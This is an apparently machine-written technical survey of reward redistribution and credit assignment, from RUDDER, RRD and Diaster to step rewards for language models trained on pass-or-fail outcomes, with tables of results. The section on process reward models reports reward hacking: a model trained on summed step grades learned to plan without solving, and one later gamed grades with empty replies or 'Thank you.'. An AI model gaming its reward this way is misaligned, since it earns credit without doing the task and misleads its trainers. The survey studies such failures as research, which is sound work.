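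The later rewards also average zero, because U_{t+1} already includes everything the agent can expect from them. A learner therefore doesn't need to look ahead, and a discount factor below 1 no longer favours the wrong action. If agent 1 always moves right twice in the six-square world, and agent 2 is equally likely to go left first or go right twice, the expected team score starts at 12.5. Agent 2's first move lowers it to 10 if it goes left, for a reward of −2.5, or raises it to 15 if it goes right, for a reward of +2.5. The token gains for the same moves were 10 and 0, which made going left more attractive whenever γ was below 2/3.

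In the telescoping identity, U_0 is the average score of the current policy, so it rises as the agent improves, and the total reward under that policy always averages zero. The designer therefore can't use the total to tell whether one policy is better than another without using the same predictor for both or adding U_0 to the first reward.

### How RUDDER builds its rewards

The exact expectations are the value function, which is hard to learn when the score is delayed. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina and colleagues) estimates them by ordinary regression on finished episodes instead of updating one estimate from another. It assumes that episodes end and that rewards are not discounted.

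The method relies on return equivalence. Two tasks are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both, so they have the same best policies. Moving reward between steps of an episode without changing the episode's total produces a return-equivalent task, so even a poor redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged.

To decide where the reward should go, RUDDER trains an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. After each step t the network gives a prediction Û_t of the final score. The main parts of its training loss are

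(Û_T − U)² + λ × the average of (Û_t − U)² over all steps

with λ = 0.1 in the experiments on Atari games. The prediction that minimises an expected squared error is the expected value, so the second term pushes each Û_t towards the expected final score.

The reward for a step is the change in the prediction, which starts at zero before the first step. Taking differences removes any error that two successive predictions share. If both are 0.1 too high, their difference is still exact.

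The network's input also affects which steps get reward. Suppose an agent must pick up a key to open a door at the end, and every state shows whether it has the key. A network can then predict the result from the last state alone, and the step where the agent picked up the key gets no reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They avoid it by giving the network the change from one state to the next. The key then appears in the input only when the agent picks it up, so the network has to store that event in memory, and its prediction changes at that step.

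The predictions are never perfect, so RUDDER adds a final reward equal to the actual score minus the sum of the rewards already given. If the prediction reached 0.9 and the agent then failed with a score of 0, this correction is −0.9.

A redistribution is optimal in their sense if the expected sum of future rewards is zero after every action. They prove that this holds exactly when the expected reward for an action is

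Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where Q refers to the original, delayed task. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the same condition to segments of a language model's reasoning. The formula uses action values because RUDDER makes each prediction just after an action, before the next state is known. In the four-step example, suppose the third action had a value of 0.6 and bad luck then lowered the expectation to 0.3. The fourth action, with a value of 0.4, earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is its advantage of 0.1 plus the earlier bad luck of −0.3. Any other action in that state would have carried the same −0.3, so the comparison between actions is still correct. The correction at the end pays the remaining 0.6.

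Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that the differences between successive predictions become useful long before the predictions are accurate. This is their reply to the objection that an accurate predictor would already be a value function, so the method assumes what it is meant to learn. They had first tried to use the LSTM as a value function and failed. In one of their test tasks, the network's errors were still too large for that purpose when RUDDER had already solved the task. The score is less uncertain late in an episode, so the network learns to predict it there first. To do so, it has to store the early events that affect the score, and those events then receive reward.

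### The original experiments

In the task called The Choice, only the first of many actions matters, because it decides whether the agent receives a bonus at the end. Random events during the rest of the episode raise or lower the score, but their effects average to zero. The table gives the mean number of episodes over 100 runs for RUDDER, a Monte Carlo learner and Q(λ), which passes rewards back along the agent's path.

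| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depended on the delay. When the delay grew 3.5-fold, Q(λ) needed 5.8 times as many episodes. That growth is closer to polynomial than exponential, so the figures don't support Arjona-Medina and colleagues' description of RUDDER's speed-up over Q(λ) as exponential.

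Trace-Back is another task, used to compare RUDDER with reward shaping. The agent must open by moving up and then right, which loses 50 points at once but earns 150 at the end. Every other opening earns 50 at once and nothing later. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 to 1,160 episodes, Q(λ) about 187,000 and ordinary potential-based shaping at least 170,000. The best variant of shaping, whose potential also depends on the action, needed about 36,000.

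This comparison puts shaping at an unnecessary disadvantage, because none of the three potentials was the expected *future* reward. With that potential, moving right after moving up would earn −50 + 150 = 100 and any other move would earn 50, minus the same starting potential, so the better move would get the higher immediate reward. The closest potential tested was the predicted total for the whole episode, which also counts the 50 points just lost or gained. Moving right then earns −50 + 100 = 50 and any other move earns 50 + 50 = 100, so the worse move still gets the higher immediate reward.

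On 52 Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and trained three runs of each version. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23. The gains were large in four games that they selected for their delayed rewards:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

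In Bowling, the network moved reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In some other games, the redistribution lowered scores. The score in Hero fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which the researchers attributed to spurious rewards, and the score in Q*bert fell from 28,763 to 16,631 because the network had overfitted to the first levels. These losses occurred even though the learner mixed advantages from the original and redistributed rewards, and gave the redistributed ones no weight when the error in the final prediction reached 20% of its maximum.

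### Fitting rewards that add up to the score

A simpler approach drops the sequence model and fits a reward r̂(s, a) to each pair of state and action, so that the rewards in every recorded episode add up to its score. The loss is

E[ (U − Σ r̂(s_t, a_t))² ]

Many sets of step rewards add up to the same score, so fitting step rewards to scores is informative only when many episodes share some steps and differ in others. Even then, there are far fewer scores than steps, so many sets of rewards may fit the data but give the agent little guidance.

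Ren and colleagues make the loss cheaper to compute and narrow down its solutions with a single change. Their randomized return decomposition, RRD, picks a random set I of K steps from an episode of T steps and scales up their sum:

E[ (U − (T/K) Σ_{t∈I} r̂(s_t, a_t))² ]

The scaled sum is correct on average, but it varies with the choice of steps, and the squared loss penalises this variation. They prove that the new loss equals the old one plus

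T² × Var(r̂) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

averaged over episodes, where Var(r̂) is the variance of the step rewards within an episode. Take an episode with a score of 6 and fitted rewards of 3, 1 and 2. With K = 1, the scaled sums are 9, 3 and 6, so the extra loss is 6 even though the fit is exact. Rewards of 2, 2 and 2 have no extra loss. RRD therefore spreads the reward evenly unless the data give a reason not to.

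When K = T, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as the original. When K = 1 and all episodes have the same length, the best reward for each state-action pair is the average of U/T over the episodes that contain it. Apart from the factor 1/T, this is uniform redistribution, an earlier method that treats all steps of an episode as contributing equally.

In simulated robot tasks of up to 1,000 steps, Ren and colleagues used K = 64 and trained 30 runs per method. RRD generally learned faster and ended with better policies than RUDDER and uniform redistribution. A version that subtracted the penalty did worse in most tasks, so the preference for even rewards, though a side effect of saving computation, contributed to RRD's better results.

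These tests suit methods that fit a sum, because the researchers built each final score by adding up the simulator's own step rewards. Other scores may not be sums of step rewards. Suppose the agent sets one of two switches at each step, and an episode scores 1 if exactly one switch ends up on and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common and the state doesn't record the first switch, the best-fitting step rewards add up to 0.5 for every episode, so they give the agent no guidance.

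### Splitting an episode in two

Diaster, the method of Lin, Wu and colleagues, in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-trajectory Reward*, keeps a sequence model but asks less of it. A recurrent network R̂ scores any stretch of an episode. For a randomly chosen cut point c, the scores of the two parts should add up to the score of the whole:

(R̂(first c steps) + R̂(remaining steps) − U)²

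Each episode can be cut into parts at many places, so a single final score provides many training examples. The score within each part doesn't have to be a sum over steps.

The difference R̂(first t + 1 steps) − R̂(first t steps) then gives a gain for each step, as with any other prefix score. This gain depends on the whole history, so Lin and colleagues train another network to predict it from the current state and action alone, with the loss

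(r̂(s_t, a_t) − [R̂(first t + 1 steps) − R̂(first t steps)])²

The average total of the learned step rewards provably matches the average score, to the extent that the sequence model fits the scores. The resulting action values differ from the true ones by an amount that depends only on the state, so the advantages are unchanged. Both results hold for one fixed policy.

Diaster did better than RUDDER in all seven robot tasks, with five runs each. It learned faster than RRD and uniform redistribution in most tasks, but did slightly worse in HumanoidStandup. The researchers varied the number of cuts in four of the tasks, and one or five cuts did best. Performance was poor with no cuts, where the network only learns to predict the final score, and with a cut at every step, where the method becomes the plain fit of step rewards. Using the history-dependent gains directly, without the second network,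 also lowered performance in all four tasks.

### Newer comparisons

RRD has since become a standard baseline. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) presents a method that estimates both a mean and a standard deviation for each step reward, and compares it on six similar tasks with RRD as the only baseline. The final scores in these tasks are again sums of hidden step rewards.

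The benefit of redistributing rewards depends on how much the delay hurts performance. In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did the reverse of redistribution by taking tasks with immediate rewards and delivering each reward k steps late. In theory, this does not change the best policy. In a task where the agent names the interval that contains a random number, performance fell as the delay grew. In a version of Cart Pole, performance did not fall steadily, and PPO still learned a nearly optimal policy.

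*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, October 2026) compared RUDDER with a method that looks for the decisive steps directly. In the test task, the agent sees one of four brands of watch and decides whether to repair it. For the next 50 steps its actions have no effect, while two counters rise at random and add to the transport costs, and then the final score arrives. The new method tests statistically which parts of the state change more often under one action than under the other. It found the correct part in all 20 runs, then averaged whole-episode scores for each decision that affects that part.

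| | RUDDER | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episodes to 95% correct decisions | 3,327 | 1,532 |
| Range over 20 runs | 1,603–10,936 | 1,196–7,757 |

The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that identifying causes produced the improvement. The only decision that matters comes at the first step, before the counters start to rise. A Monte Carlo learner would also average whole scores by brand and action at that step, but the comparison did not include one.

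The measure also hides much of the learning. Both methods had to reach 95% over a window of 750 episodes. A learner that guessed for N episodes and was always right afterwards would reach this after about N + 675 episodes. In 19 of the 20 runs, the new method finished between 1,196 and 1,221, equivalent to about 525 episodes of guessing. Its exploration rule requires 60 tries of each action for each brand, or 480 in total, so it probably determined most of the result. Selvakumar also describes a version that retrieves similar steps from a memory of past episodes, but tested it only on a language-model agent, in one run and without comparing it with RUDDER.

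### Asking a language model what caused the score

A predictor trained from scratch has to discover which events matter. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, instead show a finished episode to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ask which earlier events explain the result. The model gives each event it cites a weight between 0 and 1. If an amount m of reward reaches an event and w_c is the weight of an earlier event c, then c receives

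m × w_c / (sum of the weights)

A score of 4 with two cited events weighted 0.6 and 0.2 therefore splits into 3 and 1. The same rule can pass each share further back, to the events that explain the cited ones. In an example from Crafter, a survival game, the reward for obtaining stone moves back to making a wooden pickaxe and placing a table. The shares always add up to the amount received, so the episode's total stays the same even when the explanation is poor.

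Corcoll and colleagues tested this in Crafter with all rewards given at the end of the episode. Plain PPO performed close to random play. LaRe, which uses a language model to design the features of a learned reward, did better. Agents trained with the explanations did about as well as LaRe in episodes of up to 150 steps and earned about twice as much in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In WordCraft, where the agent combines items to create new ones, all methods solved tasks that required two combinations. Only training with the explanations worked on tasks that required three, and its results came close to those of a version given the true recipes.

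Results on video recommendations were mixed. The explanations improved one measure of how well a model separated liked videos from skipped ones, by up to 1.99 percentage points, but LaRe improved the order of the top recommendations more.

This method can mislead a learner even though it keeps the total, because it assigns the rewards in hindsight. Suppose an agent picks up a key, later opens a door and scores 1, and the explanation cites only the key. The whole reward moves to the step with the key, so the return from the door onwards is 0 whether or not the agent opens it. Learners such as PPO credit an action only with later rewards, because an action normally can't affect earlier ones. Here it can, since the step with the key earns nothing if the door stays shut, but the learner gets no signal to open the door. RUDDER's differences avoid this problem because each prediction uses only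 the steps so far. The results in WordCraft suggest that the explanations there usually cited enough of the necessary steps.

### Predictions from an older policy

An expected score depends on the policy being followed, and the agent's policy changes as it learns. Suppose one opening leads to a position that the current policy wins 40% of the time, although a better player would win 90%. With another opening, either player would win 50% of the time. A learner that looks only at the change in expected score prefers the second opening, so it may rarely visit the first position and never learn to play it well. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal redistribution is defined for a particular policy, and they keep retraining the network. Ren and colleagues consider RUDDER's need for fresh episodes a drawback, since RRD can reuse old ones.

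Reusing episodes from several policies can make a correlation look like a cause. For example, an old policy might jump in 10% of its episodes and succeed in 20%, while a newer one jumps in 90% and succeeds in 80%, even though jumping has no effect. In an equal mixture of their episodes, 74% of those with a jump succeed and 26% of those without. The predictor starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.74 after a jump or 0.26 without one, so jumping receives a reward of +0.24 and not jumping receives −0.24.

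The final correction fixes this for a learner that sums all later rewards. Under the newer policy, the expected score is 0.8 with or without a jump. The later rewards therefore average 0.06 after a jump and 0.54 without one, and both totals are 0.30 once the step's own reward is included. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) makes the same correction in conversations, where the last turn's reward is the outcome minus the credit already assigned.

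Without a correction, the agent maximises the predicted score and may learn to produce episodes whose predicted scores are too high. RRD and Diaster train the agent on their fitted rewards alone, so they rely on the fit staying accurate as the agent changes. Accurate predictions of the total score are weak evidence that it will, because the critics in Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator predicted returns well but were still wrong about individual actions.

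The correction relies on an undiscounted sum. If the later rewards in the jumping example arrive 70 steps afterwards and γ is 0.99, discounting cuts their weight by about half. Jumping is then worth 0.27 and not jumping 0.03, so the learner again prefers to jump, even though jumping does nothing.

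## Step rewards for language models judged on outcomes

Language models that learn to solve mathematics problems or carry out long computer tasks usually get one score per attempt. The model writes thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a program then checks the result and returns 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fits this into the usual theory by treating the prompt plus everything written so far as the state and the next token as the action, with every reward before the last typically zero. Researchers commonly set γ to 1 because every answer has a finite length. Even at γ = 0.9999, a reward 25,000 tokens later would keep only 8% of its value.

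Generating text also removes one source of noise. In other tasks, the change in the expected score after an action is the advantage plus the effect of chance in how the environment responds. When a model adds a token, the next state is always the old text plus that token, so the change is exactly the advantage. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem before it writes a sentence and a 50% chance afterwards, the sentence has an advantage of 0.2. This holds only while the model is writing, because an agent that runs a search or a program doesn't control the results.

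Most current methods don't estimate these changes. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic dominate, and that nearly all of them assign credit based on the attempt's full return.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

The most popular of these methods is GRPO. The model makes G attempts at the same task, with scores R_1 to R_G, and attempt i receives the advantage

Â_i = (R_i − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores + ε)

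where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every token in the attempt gets the same Â_i. If one attempt in eight passes, its tokens get about +2.65 and the tokens of the other seven get −0.38. An attempt that failed on its last line gets the same −0.38 as one that made no progress, and GRPO reinforces the wrong turns in the successful attempt as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

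If all the attempts in a group fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate that this happens in (1 − p)^G of groups, where p is the probability that an attempt passes and G is the number of attempts per group. With eight attempts, that is 66% of groups at a 5% success rate and 92% at a 1% success rate. With 16 attempts, it is 44% at a 5% success rate.

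Some training programs discard these groups and sample new ones. This wastes little compute when the groups are rare, but on hard tasks they are most common at the start of training, when a signal would help most. Moving reward between the steps of each attempt doesn't help a learner that uses only totals, because all the totals stay at zero. Either the learner has to use the rewards of individual steps, or the designer has to change what the total measures. Both approaches require a score for a partial run.

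### Resampling the rest of the answer

A training program can return to any point in a text by feeding the model everything up to that point. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this to estimate the expected score, or value, at the start of each reasoning step. The model writes nine continuations from that point, and the share that reach the correct answer is the estimate. If three of the nine continuations started before a step succeed, and six of the nine started after it do, every token in that step gets an advantage of 1/3. The last step gets the actual result minus the last estimate. Counted once per step, the advantages therefore add up to the actual result minus the value estimated from the prompt alone.

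These estimates are correct on average but noisy. When the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.24. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried one, three and nine continuations. Using more continuations slowed each round of training but improved accuracy and made training faster overall.

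The researchers trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school-level word problems and competition mathematics. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods they tried. The table compares the resources VinePPO needs with those needed by PPO, which has to train a critic.

| | 7B model | 1.1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per round of training | Up to 2 times PPO's | Up to 5 times PPO's |
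| Training steps to match PPO's best accuracy | 2.8 times fewer | 9 times fewer |
| Total time to match PPO's best accuracy | 1.51 times less | 3.0 times less |

Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked both methods' value estimates for the larger model against averages of 256 continuations. PPO's critic explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, which by the usual measure indicates a well-trained critic, but for most of training it picked the best of five possible next steps about as often as chance. Moghaddasi's wildfire critics had the same weakness. The PPO critic's errors also grew as the answer went on, perhaps because later steps resemble its training data less. An inaccurate critic may explain why GRPO, which has no critic, competes so well with PPO.

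### The probability of a reference answer

Resampling takes a lot of compute when answers are long. In a test for *RREDCoT*, estimating values at up to 40 points per answer for 30 competition problems took 100 GPU-hours. Stopping continuations early saves time but loses many of them, including some that would have reached the correct answer.

After each segment of the reasoning, RREDCoT calculates the probability that the model would give to a known correct answer if it had to answer at that point, and does the same for a worked reference solution. The model only scores these existing texts, which is much faster than generating continuations. A segment's credit is the change in the two probabilities, an approximation to RUDDER's condition for an optimal redistribution with γ = 1. The method then scales the credits into weights and multiplies GRPO's advantage by them.

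The estimate is biased because it uses one reference solution to represent every way of solving the problem. If the model takes a different but equally good approach, the reference may become less likely even though the model is making progress. RREDCoT assumes that this is rare in mathematics, where most problems have a single answer. On its test problems, the credits correlated fairly well with resampled values, especially late in the answer.

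They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 500 steps on answers of up to 25,000 tokens. The table shows the share of correct answers on five mathematics tests.

| | AIME24 | AIME25 | AIME26 | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.2% | 42.9% | 26.7% | 90.6% | 78.1% |
| GRPO | 85.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% | 91.5% | 80.4% |
| RREDCoT | 90.8% | 58.3% | 47.5% | 93.5% | 82.3% |

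RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five tests but used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. It also had access to the reference solutions, while GRPO used only the check of the final answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from redistributing the reward.

The update has two problems. The weights must add up to 1 to preserve an attempt's total, but the researchers divide each credit by the sum of the credits' absolute values. Credits of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4 become weights of 0.375, −0.125 and 0.5, which add up to 0.75. Also, when a failed attempt has a negative advantage, the formula as written gives the largest penalties to the segments that made the correct answer more likely.

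For tasks without a reference solution, the researchers suggest using the model's own successful answers. This can work only if the model sometimes succeeds.

### Milestones from a hidden answer key

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues instead built tasks in which a program can score partial progress exactly. Their collection has 1,170 tasks for agents that work with files and commands. In one, the agent has to build a clean sales database from six months of messy retail records. The task generator first creates the correct data, then gives the agent a damaged copy. Because the generator has the correct result for every stage, it can compare the agent's files with those results after each turn.

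The score Φ runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum of milestone scores, for milestones such as loading the sales records or calculating the totals. A milestone can't score higher than any milestone it depends on, so correct totals built on a wrong table earn nothing. Before accepting a task, the researchers check that 14 ways of gaming the score earn zero.

If s_0 is the starting state of the files and s_t their state after turn t, the reward for the turn is λ[Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_{t−1})], with λ = 0.25. The starting files score zero, so these rewards telescope, and a whole attempt earns

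R = 1[pass] + λΦ(s_T)

where 1[pass] is 1 if the agent submits a correct result and 0 otherwise.

Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential, because without it all failed attempts would again have the same total. Their shaping is therefore not policy-preserving, which would require setting the final potential to zero. In a test on the retail task, all 192 attempts by untrained and trained models failed, but Φ differed within each of the 24 groups.

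Keeping the final potential changes the objective. Any passing attempt still earns 1.25 and any failed one at most 0.25, but a policy that passes less often can have a higher average reward. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures are 90% complete, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures are 10% complete. Their average rewards are 0.33 and 0.27, so training favours the first. Hu and colleagues show that this reversal is possible only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. This guarantee is weak on tasks where the untrained model passes about 10% of the time or less.

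Standard GRPO uses only the total R, so the path to the final state doesn't matter. An agent that rises steadily to Φ = 0.6 gets the same reward as one that reaches 0.9 and then ruins part of its work, ending at 0.6. In their training runs, however, Hu and colleagues credited each turn with the undiscounted return from that turn onwards, minus the group's average return from the same turn.

They compared this with other rewards using a 9-billion-parameter model and 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. The table shows the average score, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt and within five attempts, and the computing time per training step.

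| Training reward | Average score | Solved, one attempt | Solved within five | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Final pass or failure only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Gains in Φ, compared across whole attempts | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| Level of Φ at each turn, γ = 0 | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |
| Gains in Φ, compared turn by turn | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |

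Partial credit clearly helped, and it reduced the compute needed for training, probably because fewer groups had to be discarded. The evidence for telescoping gains is weaker. Rewarding the agent with the level of Φ at every turn gave the same average score, although runs were longer and more of them ran out of space before submitting. The difference between 11% and 6% is one task out of 18. None of the tests gave the agent λΦ(s_T) as a single reward at the end, so they can't separate the benefit of partial credit from that of splitting it into steps.

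The main results come from larger models. After training, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of the 18 tasks within five attempts, up from 17%. This matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but those models solved 28% on a single attempt, whereas the trained model solved 16%. On selected tasks from two newer versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, its success rate rose from 9% to 14% on one version and from 4% to 10% on the other. The ablations covered only the smaller model, so the effects of the new tasks and the new reward on these gains cannot be separated.

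The three ways of scoring a partial run suit different tasks, and they differ in what the model can learn when every attempt in a group fails.

| Method | What it needs | Extra computation | Signal when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | A final check and a way to restart from any point | Nine continuations per step | Only if some continuation succeeds |
| *RREDCoT* | A reference answer and solution | 1.5 to 2 times GRPO's total | None if the final score is pass or fail |
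| Hu and colleagues | A program that can score unfinished work | Scoring the files after each turn | Whenever the attempts make different progress |

### Whether to add up process rewards

Many researchers have instead trained a separate model, called a process reward model, to grade each step of an answer. Each grade judges only its own step, so intermediate terms don't cancel out when the grades are added. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding the grades invites reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task.

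One of their examples is an answer with three planning steps followed by six flawed calculation steps. The process reward model gave the planning high scores and the errors low ones. Training on the sum made the planning steps more likely and the calculations less likely, so the language model learned to plan without solving the problem. Long answers made this worse because the possible total grows with the number of steps.

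Cheng and colleagues therefore score an answer by its lowest step grade. They multiply each grade r_i by a weight proportional to exp(−r_i/T), where T is small. As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its grade and every other step gets zero. Despite the paper's title, the learner still sums these rewards with γ = 1, but the total is now close to the lowest grade.

The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Training on the sum of the grades collapsed after 25 steps, even when the model also received verified scores for a tenth of the problems. Training on the minimum grade stayed stable for much longer and did about as well as training on verified scores alone, in around 30% as many steps. But at step 270, the model trained on the minimum without verified scores also began to hack the grades, with replies such as "Thank you." or no text at all. Adding verified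 scores for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised average accuracy on five tests to 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for verified scores alone. Most of that lead came from one test, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% compared with 60%. Averaged over the other four tests, the two models were within a point of each other.

Taking the minimum of the step grades instead of their sum removes the reward for padding an answer, but not the reward for stopping before a mistake. Suppose each planning step earns a grade of 0.9 and a wrong calculation earns −0.5. With three planning steps, the sum is 2.7 without the calculation and 2.2 with it, and every further planning step adds 0.9. The minimum is 0.9 without the calculation and −0.5 with it, and further planning steps don't change it. The remaining reward for stopping early fits the empty replies that appeared later.

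This argument doesn't apply to rewards that telescope to a true outcome. If the expected score starts at 0.5, three good planning steps might raise it to 0.8. If the model then stops, its answer scores 0, so the last reward is −0.8 and the total is −0.5. A wrong calculation gives the same total, and a correct one gives +0.5. Padding can't raise the total above the final score minus the starting expected score.

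However, the last score must come from a reliable check. If a learned grader gives that score, the model can still raise its total by fooling the grader. In another run by Cheng and colleagues, with doubled process rewards, the checker began to pass long and highly repetitive answers at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, show that maximising process rewards is safe if, after every possible history, every action that maximises the expected sum of process rewards also maximises the expected outcome. This condition is close to a definition of safety, so it doesn't specify how to write the rewards. It does show that the grades of single steps aren't enough to judge safety, because a step with a poor grade may be the best choice if it makes later steps better. Wu and colleagues note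 that potential-based shaping meets the condition. In a small task where agents choose which evidence to buy before guessing a hidden answer, they found that different process rewards led to different decisions.

### A discount that makes answers shorter

With γ = 1 and a pass-or-fail score, a correct answer gets the same reward whether it takes 500 tokens or 20,000. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a discount to favour shorter reasoning. It divides an answer into segments and estimates a potential Φ at each boundary by having the model answer immediately several times, in at most 16 tokens each time. This takes less computation than writing full continuations, but it measures whether the model could answer correctly now rather than whether it eventually will.

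Each segment then receives

A_k = R + α[γ_k Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)]

where R is the final score, α is 0.3, and s_k and s_{k+1} are the states before and after the segment. The discount γ_k falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. The term in brackets equals the gain in potential minus (1 − γ_k)Φ(s_{k+1}), which Ai and colleagues call a "reasoning tax". At γ_k = 0.9, a long segment that raises the potential from 0 to 0.3 pays 0.03, while one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 pays 0.08. Long-winded text therefore costs more once the model is close to an answer.

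Because γ_k differs from the learner's own discount of 1, the deductions remain after the gains telescope. The shaping theorem therefore doesn't apply, and training can lead to a different policy, as intended. Ai and colleagues prove that with α below 0.5, any correct answer still earns a higher total than any wrong one.

They trained three models and averaged the results over five mathematics tests:

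| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SHAPE | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | 6,111 | 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6% | 59.4% | 5,416 | 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | 9,650 | 7,404 |

Training took 1.17 times as long with eight segments per answer as with one. On AIME24, the first model used 8,772 tokens with GRPO, 6,955 with SHAPE at a fixed discount of 0.9, and 6,164 with the full method, which uses a length-dependent discount. The fixed discount therefore achieved about 70% of the reduction. Letting the discount fall to 0.7 cut usage to 4,580 tokens, but accuracy collapsed because the model stopped reasoning too early.

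Ai and colleagues also criticise an earlier method, MRT, which adds α[R − Φ(s_k)] to the final score. They argue that it encourages a model to enter bad states to collect a bonus for recovering. But Φ(s_k) is fixed before the model writes the segment, so it works as a baseline and shouldn't change the expected update. They observed more drops in potential late in MRT's training, but these may have another cause.

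### Credit for turns in a conversation

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (October 2026) uses a potential that leaves the objective unchanged. Its agents must agree on a plan through conversation, and they receive a score only at the end. In one scenario, Leo offers to help Maya with a presentation. Only Maya knows whether she can attend, which determines whether Leo should review her slides or present in her place.

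Every scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan works in both. After each turn, the training program prompts the agent for the plan it would record if the conversation ended there. A plan that works in its own version adds 0.25 to the potential. Once the private fact is available in both conversations, the potential rises by another 0.10 if the plan from the other version would fail in this one. If Maya's answer leads Leo to switch from an unsuitable plan to the right one in each version, the reward for that turn is 0.35.

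The potential is zero at the start and at the end, and γ is 1, so each conversation keeps its original total. The last turn receives the remaining 0.65 if the final result earns 1, and −0.35 if it earns 0. Because the totals are unchanged, standard GRPO would train the same way as with the original reward. The researchers instead trained with PPO, which uses the reward of each turn.

After 384 training conversations with the new method, an 8-billion-parameter model reached an acceptable outcome in 28.3% of 240 test tasks, up from 20.4%. Ordinary PPO reached 25.0% and GRPO 26.3%. The new method succeeded on 8 more tasks than PPO and 5 more than GRPO, too few to be confident that the redistribution caused the improvement. GRPO also trained on half as many scenarios because it needed more conversations for each one. The potential rewards only workable plans, but the new method and GRPO both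 produced one in 52.9% of tasks. The new method's lead over GRPO came from a separate check, in which a language model judged whether the conversation supported the recorded plan.
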